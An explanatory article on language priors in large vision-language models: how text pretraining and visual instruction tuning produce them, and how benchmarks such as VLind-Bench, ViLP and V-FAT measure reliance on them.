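# Language priors in large vision-language models: how text pretraining and visual instruction tuning cause them

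## How vision-language models are built and what a language prior is

A large vision-language model (LVLM) takes images and text as input and writes text. People use these models to describe photographs, read charts and answer questions about pictures. Most LVLMs began as language models that engineers trained on text alone and only later adapted to accept images. The text training leaves the model with expectations about which answers are likely, and these can override what the picture shows. *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (Long, Oh and colleagues, 2025) introduces the problem with the example of a user who asks for the colour of a banana in a photograph. The model may answer "yellow" even though the banana is green.

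Newer models still make this kind of error. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, put together 4,500 questions about pictures of rare but possible scenes and asked 24 models each question twice, first without the image and then with it. When GPT-5.5 got a question wrong without the image, it gave the same wrong answer with the image 26% of the time. The rate was 30% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 29% for the preview version of Gemini 3 Flash. In one example, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum whose correct answer is 114. When told to report what he wrote, most of the leading models answered 114.

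### From a language model to a vision-language model

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It works by next-token prediction: from the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The product of these probabilities is the probability of a whole text,

p(t₁, …, tₙ) = p(t₁) · p(t₂ | t₁) · … · p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁),

and training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that real texts receive a high probability. Nothing in the formula requires the context to consist of words. As the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains, visual tokens can stand in the context too, and they then shift the probabilities of the words that follow.

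The network represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Attention updates each vector with a weighted mix of the vectors of other tokens, usually earlier ones. The network computes these weights anew for each input, so the image can contribute a lot or very little to a given word in the answer. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, more specific dataset.

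LLaVA-1.5 shows how the parts fit together, and several of the experiments on language priors use it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, built it from two networks that already existed and a small new one. The backbone is Vicuna v1.5, a version of Meta's language model LLaMA 2 that its developers had fine-tuned on about 150,000 chatbot conversations. The vision encoder is OpenAI's CLIP, which had learned from pairs of images and texts on the web. It cuts a picture of 336 by 336 pixels into 576 square patches and returns a vector for each. These vectors mean nothing to the backbone, so a projector translates them. In the first LLaVA, the projector of Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, was a single matrix W:

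H = W · Z,

where Z holds the encoder's vectors and H the visual tokens, which have the same length as the backbone's word vectors. LLaVA-1.5 has a two-layer network in place of W. The backbone then processes visual tokens and question as one sequence.

Visual training has two stages. The alignment stage uses 558,000 images with captions. Each image is paired with a short request to describe it, and the caption is the target answer. Only the projector's weights change; the encoder and the backbone stay frozen. The stage makes one pass through the data, which takes about 2,200 updates and six hours on eight A100 processors.

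At the end of the alignment stage, the backbone is still exactly Vicuna. Without the visual tokens, the LVLM assigns the same probabilities to answers as the text-only model did, so any prior it has at this point comes from text. However, it can already use images. At this stage, Liu and colleagues' model answered a question about the colour of a man's shirt by describing the shirt as yellow.

The second stage, visual instruction tuning, uses 665,000 examples, each an instruction with a model answer. It updates the projector and the backbone while the encoder stays frozen, and the training loss covers only the answer tokens. This stage takes about 5,200 updates and 20 hours. The data combine 158,000 conversations, descriptions and reasoning exercises, which a text-only version of GPT-4 wrote from captions and object coordinates, with several academic question-answering datasets and 40,000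 conversations that have no image. Because this stage updates the backbone, it is the first part of visual training that can change how the backbone answers when there is no image.

Not every LVLM is trained this way. The developers of InstructBLIP, a model from the same year, trained its connecting module on 129 million image-text pairs and kept the language model frozen even during instruction tuning. In the LLaVA family, both visual stages use little data compared with text pretraining. *Looking Beyond Text* (Zhao, Si and colleagues, 2024) compares the 558,000 to 1.3 million examples in these stages with the 15 trillion tokens used to pretrain the language model Llama 3.

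### The prior, the image contribution and the bias

Let x be the question, v the image and y an answer. An LVLM computes p(y|x,v), the probability of the answer given both inputs. The language prior is p(y|x), the probability of the same answer given the text alone. *Residual Decoding* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) defines it this way, following *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Every model that can answer a question without an image has a language prior, and having one is not a flaw.

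The image contribution measures how far the picture moves the model away from its prior:

log p(y|x,v) − log p(y|x).

The score is positive when the image makes the answer more probable and negative when the image makes it less probable. Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Focusing Where Vision Matters*, computed it for single words in the tuning data of LLaVA-1.5, using the model after the alignment stage and a blurred picture to stand in for no picture. The word "white" scored 3.59 and "black" 6.08, while "the" scored 0.03. In natural logarithms, 3.59 means that the image made the word about 36 times as probable. They also scored one sentence about a white cat against different photographs. Its average per token was 0.92 with the matching photograph and −0.52 with a photograph of a dog.

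Language bias is the tendency to follow the prior when the image calls for a different answer. In *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) test for it by asking a model to fill the gap in "Some women are playing __ on the beach", first from the text alone and then with a photograph. The photograph shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball. If the model chooses "volleyball" from the text alone and keeps that answer when given the photograph, instead of switching to "soccer", the case counts as biased.

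Papers use these terms inconsistently. Long and colleagues, for instance, use "language prior" for the reliance on text patterns itself. The distinction is useful because a model could have a strong prior but a small bias. For example, it could assign a very high probability to "yellow" when asked the colour of a banana without a picture, and still name the right colour whenever it has one.

### The banana, worked through

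Bayes' rule connects the prior to the final answer:

p(y|x,v) = p(y|x) · p(v|x,y) / p(v|x).

The term p(v|x,y) is the probability of this particular picture if y is the true answer. For two competing answers the denominator cancels:

p(green|x,v) / p(yellow|x,v) = [p(green|x) / p(yellow|x)] · [p(v|x,green) / p(v|x,yellow)].

The last bracket is the likelihood ratio, which expresses how much better the picture fits a green banana than a yellow one.

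Suppose that the text alone gives "yellow" a probability of 0.90 and "green" 0.05. Yellow is then 18 times as likely as green, so the model will answer "green" only if the picture provides a likelihood ratio of more than 18 in favour of green. With a ratio of 10, the odds of green against yellow are 10/18, or about 0.56. Leaving other colours aside, green has a probability of 36% and yellow 64%, so the model answers "yellow". With a ratio of 30, the odds are 30/18, or about 1.67. Green then has a probability of 62.5%, and the model correctly answers "green".

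In the failing case, the image raised the probability of "green" from about 5% to 36%, so its contribution to the right answer was clearly positive, but the model still answered "yellow". In logarithms, yellow's head start is ln 18 ≈ 2.89. To overcome it, the image contribution to "green" minus the image contribution to "yellow" must be larger than 2.89. A ratio of 10 gives a difference of ln 10 ≈ 2.30, which is too small, while a ratio of 30 gives ln 30 ≈ 3.40, which is enough.

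Suppose a blurred photograph of a yellow banana under greenish shop lighting favours green by 2 to 1. A model without a prior would answer "green". With the same prior as before, the combined odds are 9 to 1 for yellow, so the model answers correctly. Most bananas in photographs are yellow, so a model that ignored this would make more mistakes on unclear pictures.

Whether the prior helps therefore depends on the cases a model is used on. Lin and colleagues show this for matching captions to images. They assume that things look the same in training and in use, and that only the frequencies can differ. If the captions are as frequent in use as they were in training, the best score for a caption t given an image i is the model's own p(t|i), which includes the prior. If all captions are equally frequent in use, the best score is p(t|i)/p(t), which divides the prior out. For cases in between,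 they use p(t|i)/p(t)^α, with α between 0 and 1. In a collection with as many green bananas as yellow ones, α would be 1, and a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of one color would be ample evidence for it.

Bayes' rule relates p(y|x,v) to p(y|x) only if both come from a single consistent distribution. An LVLM computes them in separate runs, and next-token training does not force them to be consistent. Lin and colleagues found that dividing out part of the prior could improve accuracy even on the models' training data, which suggests that the two are inconsistent. Training and test frequencies are the same in that case, so the correction would not have helped a model with correct probabilities. This looks like language bias in the strict sense, where a model gives the prior more weight than the evidence justifies.

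### Errors that resemble language bias

Hallucination is a broader term than language prior. Chen and colleagues define it as content that is irrelevant to the image or contradicts it, and they attribute it to weak alignment between vision and language, training objectives, and statistical bias from pretraining. Zhao and colleagues name language bias as the main cause. That seems too strong, because Liu and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 invented details in long descriptions much less often when they raised the input resolution to 448 by 448 pixels. They suspect that a model learns to invent details when its training answers describe ones too fine for it to detect. In the terms of the banana example, low resolution also weakens the likelihood ratio, which makes the answer depend more on the prior, so low resolution and the language prior can both contribute to the same wrong answer.

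A model may also fail to perceive the relevant thing. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) notes that most remedies for visual errors assume this inability, although a model can have useful visual information and not use it. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), when a model answered "yellow" for a blue banana, a simple classifier could read "blue" from its internal state about as well as when the model answered correctly. In the biased cases from Fang and colleagues' beach-scene experiments, Google's Gemma 3 4B still confirmed 93% of the time that the right thing, such as soccer, was in the picture. Qwen2.5-VL 7B did so only 64% of the time, so a fair share of its apparent bias may come from poor perception. *VLind-Bench* (2024) describes another confounding factor, which it calls commonsense bias: even language models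 without vision tend to avoid statements that go against common sense.

Deference to false text in the prompt differs from a language prior. *Words or Vision* (2025) tests this deference by pairing images with false descriptions written to lead to a wrong answer. If a prompt states that the banana is brown, p(brown|x) rises because x now includes that statement, not because of anything the model memorised about bananas. Both failures favour text over the image, but fixing one may not fix the other.

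Models sometimes follow the image instead of the language prior. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) asked five models what is normally true while showing them an image. Accuracy was 86–96% when the image agreed with the usual facts, but fell to 18–56% when the image was counterfactual, meaning that it contradicted them, because the models answered from the image instead of from prior knowledge.

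### Where the prior comes from: VQA and after

Well before LVLMs existed, researchers found language priors in visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering free-form questions about photographs. VQA systems at the time learned to choose among the most frequent answers in the task's own training set, and those answers were unevenly distributed. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is" and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a …" scored 87%. For their new dataset, VQA v2, they paired questions with a second, similar photograph that called for a different answer. Annotators could not find such a photograph for 22% of the questions. In one typical case, they needed a banana that was not yellow. The strongest system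 they tested, trained on the old data, scored 60.4% on the old questions and 54.2% on the balanced ones. Some imbalance remained in the new training set, where "2" was still the right answer to 27% of the "how many" questions, according to *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering* (2019). In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) re-sorted VQA v2 so that each type of question had different common answers in training and in testing. The same system's score dropped from 59.7% to 36.3%. Because the answer frequencies had changed but the kind of photograph had not, the drop points to the training answers as the source of the prior.

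In an LVLM, most of the prior may instead come from the language model backbone, which was trained on text about yellow bananas long before it received any visual tokens. Fang and colleagues define the bias as originating in the language model, and Long and colleagues infer the same origin from the far greater extent of text pretraining. The older source, the answer frequencies in question-answering datasets, is still present, since VQA v2 supplies 83,000 of the 665,000 examples used in LLaVA-1.5's visual instruction tuning.

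## How reliance on language priors is measured

Researchers usually detect a language prior from a model's answers, without access to its weights or training data. They leave out the picture, show a picture that contradicts what is usually true, or add a misleading statement to the question. Factors other than a language prior can also affect the score from each method.

### Blind tests

In a blind test, the model gets the question without the image. If it answers correctly more often than chance, something other than the image makes the right answer likely. The early VQA datasets had this weakness, as do some newer benchmarks in which a model matches images with captions. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) reports that Lin and colleagues ignored the image and used only the caption's probability as text, estimated with a captioning model. This worked well on ARO, Crepe and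 SugarCrepe, among others, but the balanced benchmarks Winoground and EqBen penalised it.

*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) describes blind tests of 16 LVLMs and 22 text-only language models. For most LVLMs, the researchers deleted the visual tokens from the input. Gemini Pro Vision and CogVLM-Chat did not work without a picture, so the researchers gave them a plain grey one. They also built a benchmark, MMStar, by removing questions that language models could answer blind. The text-only models did so poorly on the remaining 1,500 questions that they were difficult to compare, so the researchers put two worked examples into the prompt. A low blind score can thus reflect trouble with the format of a task as well as a weak prior.

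*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) checked how well this filtering had worked. A pool of models was exactly as accurate without the image as with it on 303 of MMStar's questions, or 20.2%. Most of these ties are coincidences, since the audit estimated that 17.0% of the questions would tie even if the answers given without the image were unrelated to the questions. The remaining 3.2 percentage points are about 48 questions.

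The audit also lists flaws that a benchmark score can hide, such as wrong answer keys and correct answers that appear too often in one position. If the correct option is C unusually often, a model that picks C more often than the other options will beat chance without any knowledge of the subject.

Even a well-controlled blind test measures only the prior. To measure the bias, researchers also need to run the model with the image, as Ma and colleagues did. Fang and colleagues tested models on 2,839 fill-in-the-gap items with images and found that the stronger the prior, the less often the model completed the sentence correctly (regression coefficients of −1.74 for Gemma 3 4B and −1.91 for Gemma 3 12B). This is a correlation, and items with strong priors may also have been harder in other ways.

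The result also depends on what replaces the picture. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o questions with predictable answers. The model did worse with shrunken, blurred or pixelated versions of the matching pictures than with no picture. Blurring the picture, as Lee and Hwang did, may therefore not reveal the same prior as removing it. *VLind-Bench* tried single-colour pictures and pictures of text as neutral input, but neither worked, and some commercial models returned error messages.

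### Counterfactual images

Researchers count a model as relying on its language prior if it gives the usual answer about a counterfactual image, but poor perception or commonsense bias can lead to the same answer.

*VLind-Bench* has three preliminary tests to exclude such explanations. Its developers had GPT-4 write descriptions of odd situations on 11 topics, such as diet, climate and landmarks, and had DALL-E 3 draw them. Three graduate students then voted on which to keep. The final benchmark has 302 situations and 2,576 images. In one of them, the Statue of Liberty holds a sword. Each test presents a true and a false statement, and the model passes only if it judges both correctly:

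- **Knowledge:** The model sees an ordinary picture of the statue and judges, by common sense, whether it holds a torch and whether it holds a sword.
- **Perception:** The model sees the counterfactual picture and judges whether it contains the Statue of Liberty and whether it contains an umbrella.
- **Commonsense bias:** The model sees the counterfactual picture, together with a sentence stating that the statue holds a sword instead of a torch. The prompt tells it to forget common sense and follow the context.
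- **Language prior:** The model sees the same picture and judges the same two statements, but without the explanatory sentence.

The main score includes only the cases in which the model passed the first three tests:

S_LP = cases passed in the language prior test / cases passed in all three earlier tests.

The comparison between the last two tests is the most informative. If a model accepts the sword when a sentence mentions it but rejects it when only the picture shows it, a tendency to reject odd facts cannot alone explain the error.

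Among 2024 models, GPT-4o scored 89.8%, Gemini Pro Vision 79.0% and LLaVA-NEXT 72B 58.6%. Within a model family, larger backbones tended to score higher. The preliminary tests strongly affected the results. LLaVA-1.5 13B and InstructBLIP 7B both passed the language prior test in about 21% of all cases, but their S_LP scores were 42.0% and 14.6%. LLaVA-1.5 7B scored zero on both knowledge and perception, as would a model that answered "true" to every statement, so none of its cases counted towards S_LP.

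The perception test checks whether the model recognises the statue but not whether it can see the sword, so a model that overlooks the sword can pass and then appear to rely on its prior. The results for weight suggest a related problem. OmniLMM 12B scored 81.4% overall but zero on weight, and GPT-4o scored only 61.0% on it. The developers suspect that models lack a robust concept of weight, but weight may also be difficult to show in a picture.

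The wording of the prompt also affects scores. When the developers replaced the request for a one-word answer with "Let's think step by step", LLaVA-NEXT 72B rose from 58.6% to 72.8%, while OmniLMM fell from 81.4% to 50.8%. The smaller models often answered before giving their reasoning.

ViLP, the benchmark of Luo and colleagues, consists of 300 questions with three pictures each. The predictable answer is correct for one picture, and unlikely answers are correct for the other two. For a question about the shape of a soccer ball, for instance, one picture shows a ring-shaped ball. In the standard version, a statement that hints at the predictable answer precedes the question. Without any picture, GPT-4o gave the predictable answer 92% of the time with the hint and 71% without it, and it almost never gave either of the unlikely answers.

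On the pictures that call for unlikely answers, people scored 98.3%. The best of the 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 70.0%, GPT-4o 66.2% and LLaVA-1.5 7B 29.7%. The hints make these scores harder to interpret, because a model may be following the text in the prompt rather than what it learned in training. When Luo and colleagues removed the hints, LLaVA-1.5 13B improved from 35.3% to 41.5%, as expected if the hints had misled it. But GPT-4o fell from 66.2% to 56.0%, and Luo and colleagues suspect the hints had helped it by clarifying what the question was about.

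ViLP also requires one-word answers, and some models do not comply. Cambrian-1 8B scored 8.7% with the hints, but it broke the one-word format in 62% of cases. Counting its correct longer answers would raise the score to 47.9%. The low score therefore reflects failure to follow instructions more than reliance on language priors.

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) uses neutrally worded questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?", about altered pictures of well-known things. For example, a puma has a fifth leg, or the Adidas logo has a fourth stripe. The test also covers flags, chess pieces, game boards, optical illusions and grids with a repeating pattern. Five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures correctly, but their accuracy averaged 17% on the altered pictures.

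That average includes the illusions, whose yes-or-no questions a guesser would get right half the time. On the other six topics, accuracy averaged about 11%, and for animal legs it was 2%. Vo and colleagues also report a bias rate, the share of answers that match the usual fact or pattern, which was 76%. The bias rate adds information that accuracy alone doesn't give, because a model that merely counts badly should also give numbers other than the expected one. GPT-5, which they tested later, had an accuracy of 31% and a bias rate of 57%. It scored 85% on chess pieces but only 5% on animal legs.

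Poor counting still accounts for part of the failure. Three models trained to point at objects and count them averaged 36% accuracy, and one of them, Moondream-2B, reached 74% on animal legs with only two billion parameters. People with limited viewing time scored between about 45% and 96%. Removing the background raised the accuracy of the five original models from 17% to 38% and reduced their bias rate from 76% to 35%. Vo and colleagues conclude that the background prompts the usual answer. Objects may also be easier to count in a simpler picture, although higher resolution made little difference.

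Language alone does not easily explain the results on the patterned grids. Vo and colleagues invented the grids, so no model can have memorised the right number of marks in a given cell. Even so, the five models counted the marks in the one irregular cell correctly only 22% of the time, and 43% of their answers matched the pattern of the surrounding cells. So a model can give the expected answer because of a regularity in the picture itself. *CounterCount* (2026) also uses pictures that conflict with the typical number of ears or wheels. It identifies another source of error in an earlier benchmark, CDH-Bench, which contained ambiguous images and did not mark the region with the relevant evidence.

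### Prior knowledge and misleading prompts

*V-FAT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests reliance on prior knowledge ("internal corpus bias") separately from deference to a misleading prompt ("external instruction bias"). It has 4,026 questions at three levels, based on about 800 counterfactual images, many from *VLind-Bench*. Level 1 pairs an unusual picture with a neutral question. Level 2 pairs an ordinary picture with a false statement about it. Level 3 pairs an unusual picture with a false statement that things are as usual, so both the prior and the prompt contradict the picture.

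Half of the questions are multiple-choice, and the other half require a short written answer, which another language model grades. The table shows the accuracy of four of the 12 models.

| Model | Choice, L1 | Choice, L2 | Choice, L3 | Written, L1 | Written, L2 | Written, L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77% | 83% | 77% | 69% | 78% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92% | 79% | 95% | 80% | 71% | 77% |
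| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66% | 60% | 55% | 62% | 65% | 49% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 80% | 77% | 74% | 71% | 48% | 62% |

Levels 1 and 3 are the best pair to compare, because both use unusual pictures and only the prompt changes. In multiple choice, the misleading prompt lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score by about 11 percentage points. It made almost no difference to GPT-5.1, and Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better with it. Level 2 is harder to compare with the others because its pictures are ordinary, so the prior favours the right answer.

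Wang and colleagues call Level 3 the most difficult, but in the written format seven of the 12 models did worst at Level 2. This may be because the written Level 2 questions ask the model to explain the scene under the false premise, so a model that accepts the premise is partly doing what the user asked.

Accuracy does not distinguish between a model that repeats the suggested error and one that makes some other mistake. Wang and colleagues therefore combine accuracy A with resistance R, which is one minus the share of answers that match the suggested error. Their visual robustness score is the harmonic mean of the two:

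VRS = 2AR / (A + R).

Suppose two models are both 60% accurate. If the first gives the suggested wrong answer 30% of the time, its R is 0.7 and its VRS is about 0.65. If the second does so only 10% of the time, its R is 0.9 and its VRS is 0.72. Separating the suggested error from other errors is important for written answers, because a third of them matched neither the picture nor the suggested error. About 17% of written answers followed the text, compared with 32% in multiple choice, where the suggested wrong answer is one of the options.

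*VTK-Bench* (Lu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adapts the ViLP material so that, in a single question, the picture, the prompt and prior knowledge each point to a different answer. The model's choice indicates which source it followed. In one case, the picture shows a drone with eight propellers, the prompt mentions six, and drones usually have four. Before this test, the model must answer correctly about an ordinary picture and choose the usual answer when there is no picture. Each of the 11 models passed both checks on at least 93% of the 300 samples.

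Of the two 2026 models in the comparison, Gemma 4 31B gave the answer shown in the picture in 80% of cases, the usual answer expected from its prior in 18% and the answer in the prompt in 2%. For Qwen3.8-27B, the figures were 70%, 28% and 2%. All 11 models gave the usual answer more often than the one in the prompt, though the small Qwen3-VL 2B did so only slightly more often (43% versus 40%).

The figures for the prior may be too high. The usual answer is always option A in the main test, and the right answer is option A in both preliminary checks. A model that always chose A would therefore pass every check and then appear to follow its prior 100% of the time. Lu and colleagues swapped the positions of the other two answers between the two halves of the test, which controls for answer position in the comparison between picture and prompt but not in the figure for the prior. They also did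 not check whether the model could perceive the unusual detail, such as the eight propellers. Models that cannot count them may fall back on four.

The two benchmarks can give different impressions of the same model. Lu and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL 8B followed its prior in 34% of cases and the prompt in 11%, which makes the prior look like the main problem. But on Wang and colleagues' written questions, the same model scored only 48% with a misleading prompt and an ordinary picture, compared with 71% with a neutral question and an unusual picture. In multiple choice, the gap was only three percentage points. The question format therefore partly determines which influence looks stronger.

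### What the scores can reveal about causes

In a behavioural test, researchers can find which part of the input causes an error by changing that part and keeping the rest the same. For example, Vo and colleagues found that writing the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above each picture lowered the models' average accuracy from 17% to 13%. They take this as evidence that the bias comes from text.

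The experiment does not establish where the models learned the association. A model could have learned that a puma has four legs from books, photographs of pumas or their captions. Vo and colleagues assume that models know the number of legs from both text and images. The label "internal corpus bias" implies that Level 1 errors come from text pretraining, and Wang and colleagues attribute Level 2 errors to instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. But their scores come from finished models and would be the same if both kinds of error had another origin.

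Comparing an LVLM with its backbone, the language model it was built on, can show how bias differs after visual training. *VLind-Bench* reports text-only results for several backbones on its commonsense bias test, which checks whether a model will accept facts that contradict common sense. Vicuna 13B passed in 69% of cases, while LLaVA-1.5 13B, which is built on it, passed in only 32%. OmniLMM 12B passed in 80%, compared with 41% for its backbone, Zephyr 7B. Visual training was thus associated with more commonsense bias in LLaVA-1.5 and less in OmniLMM.

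Even this comparison changes two things at once. The LVLMs received a picture along with the text, and they had also gone through several steps of visual training, any of which could have caused the difference. To attribute the difference to one step, researchers would have to train versions of a model that differ only in that step and give them the same test.

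## What a language model learns about the visible world from text

The more often and consistently the training text repeats an expectation, such as that bananas are yellow, the more strongly the backbone learns it. The expectation's accuracy depends on how well frequencies in text match frequencies in the world, and for visible things they often match poorly.

### How training turns frequencies into probabilities

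Pretraining reduces a loss, which is the sum of −log p(t|C) over all positions in the training text. Here t is the token that actually came next and C is the context before it. Suppose that C occurs N times and that token t follows it nₜ times. Together, these N positions add

L(C) = −Σ nₜ · log p(t|C)

to the loss. With fₜ = nₜ/N for the observed frequencies, this is the same as

L(C) = N · [H(f) + KL(f‖p)].

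The entropy H(f) depends only on the text, so training cannot change it. The divergence KL(f‖p) measures how far the model's probabilities are from the observed frequencies, and it is zero only when the two are equal. The lowest loss therefore comes from

p(t|C) = nₜ / N.

Suppose that "The colour of a banana is" occurs 1,000 times, followed by "yellow" 900 times, "green" 50 times and something else 50 times. The best prediction gives "yellow" a probability of 0.90 and "green" a probability of 0.05. This is the same prior as in the earlier example.

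Repetition matters because of the factor N. If the model gave "yellow" a probability of only 0.60, and gave 0.20 each to "green" and to all other words combined, its loss on these sentences would be about 226 above the minimum. If the context occurred only 20 times in the same proportions, the same error would add about 4.5, so correcting it would reduce the loss much less. However, repetition produces a confident prediction only if the continuation is consistent. "The colour of the car is" may be just as common, but no single colour follows it 90% of the time.

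Most long contexts occur once or never in the training text, so the model has to generalise from similar ones. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, compared a small model's predictions with simple counting rules. For each word of the context, a rule either keeps it, drops it or accepts any word in its place. Given "the tired dog", for example, one rule counts which words follow "the [any word] dog" in the training text. The model's most probable next token matched that of the best-fitting rule in 79% of cases on children's stories and 68% on Wikipedia. These figures don't show how well the rules would forecast the model's predictions, because Nguyen chose the best-fitting rule after seeing each prediction.

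*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes a pretrained model as approximating the distribution of its training text. The loss compares the model's predictions only with that text, not with actual bananas.

### Repeated facts

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how repetition in the training text affects a model's accuracy on factual questions, such as where Dante was born. For each question, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, here Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

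Questions about rare facts might simply be harder, so they also ran an experiment. They took questions with different numbers of relevant documents, deleted all those documents from a training set and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest. Compared with a model trained on the full set, it did much worse on the questions that had lost many documents and only slightly worse on those that had lost few. This suggests that repetition itself improves recall. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in models' recall of scholarly references. Across 16 models, model size and topic frequency in the training data together explained 60% of the variance in recall.

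A model could recall a fact well and still answer differently when the input contradicts it. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) tested this in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* by giving text-only models a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asking for the country's capital. They paired every country with every other country's capital, which gave about 63,000 prompts. The more often a country appeared in the pretraining text, the more often the models answered with its real capital. Larger models also gave the memorised answer more often.

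Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the test on 31 models. They confirmed the effect of size, but the effect of frequency appeared clearly in only 17 models and was absent in the largest, Qwen3-32B. One explanation they consider is the amount of training text, which was 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3 and 300 billion for the older Pythia models. With that much text, even rare facts may occur often enough for a model to store them firmly. The colour of a banana is a common fact, so modern backbones have presumably all stored it.

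Even when a model has firmly stored a fact, its answer can also depend on the question's wording and on post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In Qwen3-14B, rewording the question changed the probability of the memorised answer by up to 95 percentage points. Post-training lowered this probability by an average of 13 points in the Qwen3 family and raised it by 21 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral 3. Many LVLMs use a backbone that has already been post-trained, so text pretraining may not be the only reason a backbone keeps giving memorised answers.

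### Reporting bias

People rarely write down what everyone knows, so how often they write about something differs from how often it occurs. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) call this difference reporting bias in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*. For example, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) note in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that the phrase "people murder" is more common than "people breathe".

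Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) found in *The World of an Octopus* that "green banana" appears about 4.3 times as often as "yellow banana" in the Google Books collection. A model that learned colours only from the word before "banana" would therefore have a prior in favour of green.

To test whether models inherit this bias, Paik and colleagues asked crowdworkers how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 basic colours. They then compared the ratings with word counts. In Google Books, a colour word came before 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and 20.3% of mentions of objects that can have any colour, such as cars.

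Next, they had text-only models from the GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT families complete sentences such as "Most bananas are __". For objects with one typical colour, the models' predictions matched the word counts more closely than the human ratings, with average correlations of 0.63 and 0.40. Paik and colleagues also conclude that the models do worst on these objects. The evidence for this is weaker, since the correlation with human ratings was only slightly higher, at 0.43, for objects that can have any colour.

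Larger models gave a different result. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested models on the same objects, with five worked examples in the prompt. For objects with one typical colour, choosing the most frequent colour word in Google Books gives the right answer 44% of the time. The smallest GPT-3 model scored 20% and the largest, with about 175 billion parameters, scored 82%. Google's PaLM rose from 53% with 8 billion parameters to 81% with 540 billion, while the correlation between its predictions and the word counts fell slightly.

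A model might learn the right colour from text that mentions the wrong one more often because "A __ banana" and "Most bananas are __" are different contexts with different continuations. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models may pick up the significance of words such as "most", or learn from longer passages than the two- and three-word phrases in the counts. They could not check either explanation because they did not have the models' training text.

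Reporting bias makes a language model less likely to answer that bananas are yellow. RoBERTa, with 335 million parameters, ranked "green" first as the colour of most bananas. A large backbone is more likely to have learned that bananas are yellow, but this correct expectation conflicts with a photograph of a green banana. Better knowledge of what is usual can therefore strengthen the prior against unusual pictures.

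Colour may be an easy case. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) extended the comparison to shape, material, size and which things tend to appear together. According to Liu and colleagues, larger models did no better in that study, but the models in such earlier studies usually had only several hundred million parameters. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) summarises other studies of text-only models. In one, the relations between colour words inside the models matched human colour perception. In another, the models' ratings of words agreed least with people's ratings on sensory and motor qualities.

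Image captions have reporting biases too. A person with no special reason to count will write "a group of cats" rather than "six cats". Kamath and colleagues searched training data for words about position, number, negation and time, then checked samples by hand to see whether the words described something visible. In LAION, a collection of over two billion captioned web images, they estimate that 0.1% of captions describe spatial relations and 1.7% give a count, while the word "black" alone occurs in 3.2%.

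Kamath and colleagues found that more data and larger models did not remove the resulting weaknesses, but captions helped when annotators were instructed to include the missing information. They attribute the contrast with colour to how the concepts combine. Black looks roughly the same on shoes and on a horse, whereas "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam". The shortage of counts may also contribute to the errors with five-legged animals in the previous section, because a model with little training in counting is more likely to fall back on the usual number of legs.

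Training on images can still correct some of what models get wrong from text. Paik and colleagues trained small networks to predict the human colour ratings from the internal representations of different models. For new objects, predictions based on CLIP had a correlation of 0.64 with the ratings, compared with about 0.55 for the best text-only model. *Is BERT Blind?* (2023) found the same kind of colour bias in LAION's captions, which makes it unlikely that models trained on images do better merely because their text is less biased.

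### Which texts prepare a model for images

The object-colour studies compare finished models, which differ in many ways besides their training text. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained their own backbones on different texts and then gave them all the same visual training. They ran more than 100 controlled experiments, using 500,000 GPU-hours. They call knowledge from text that makes visual tasks easier to learn or perform a "visual prior", which is a broader concept than the language prior, p(y|x).

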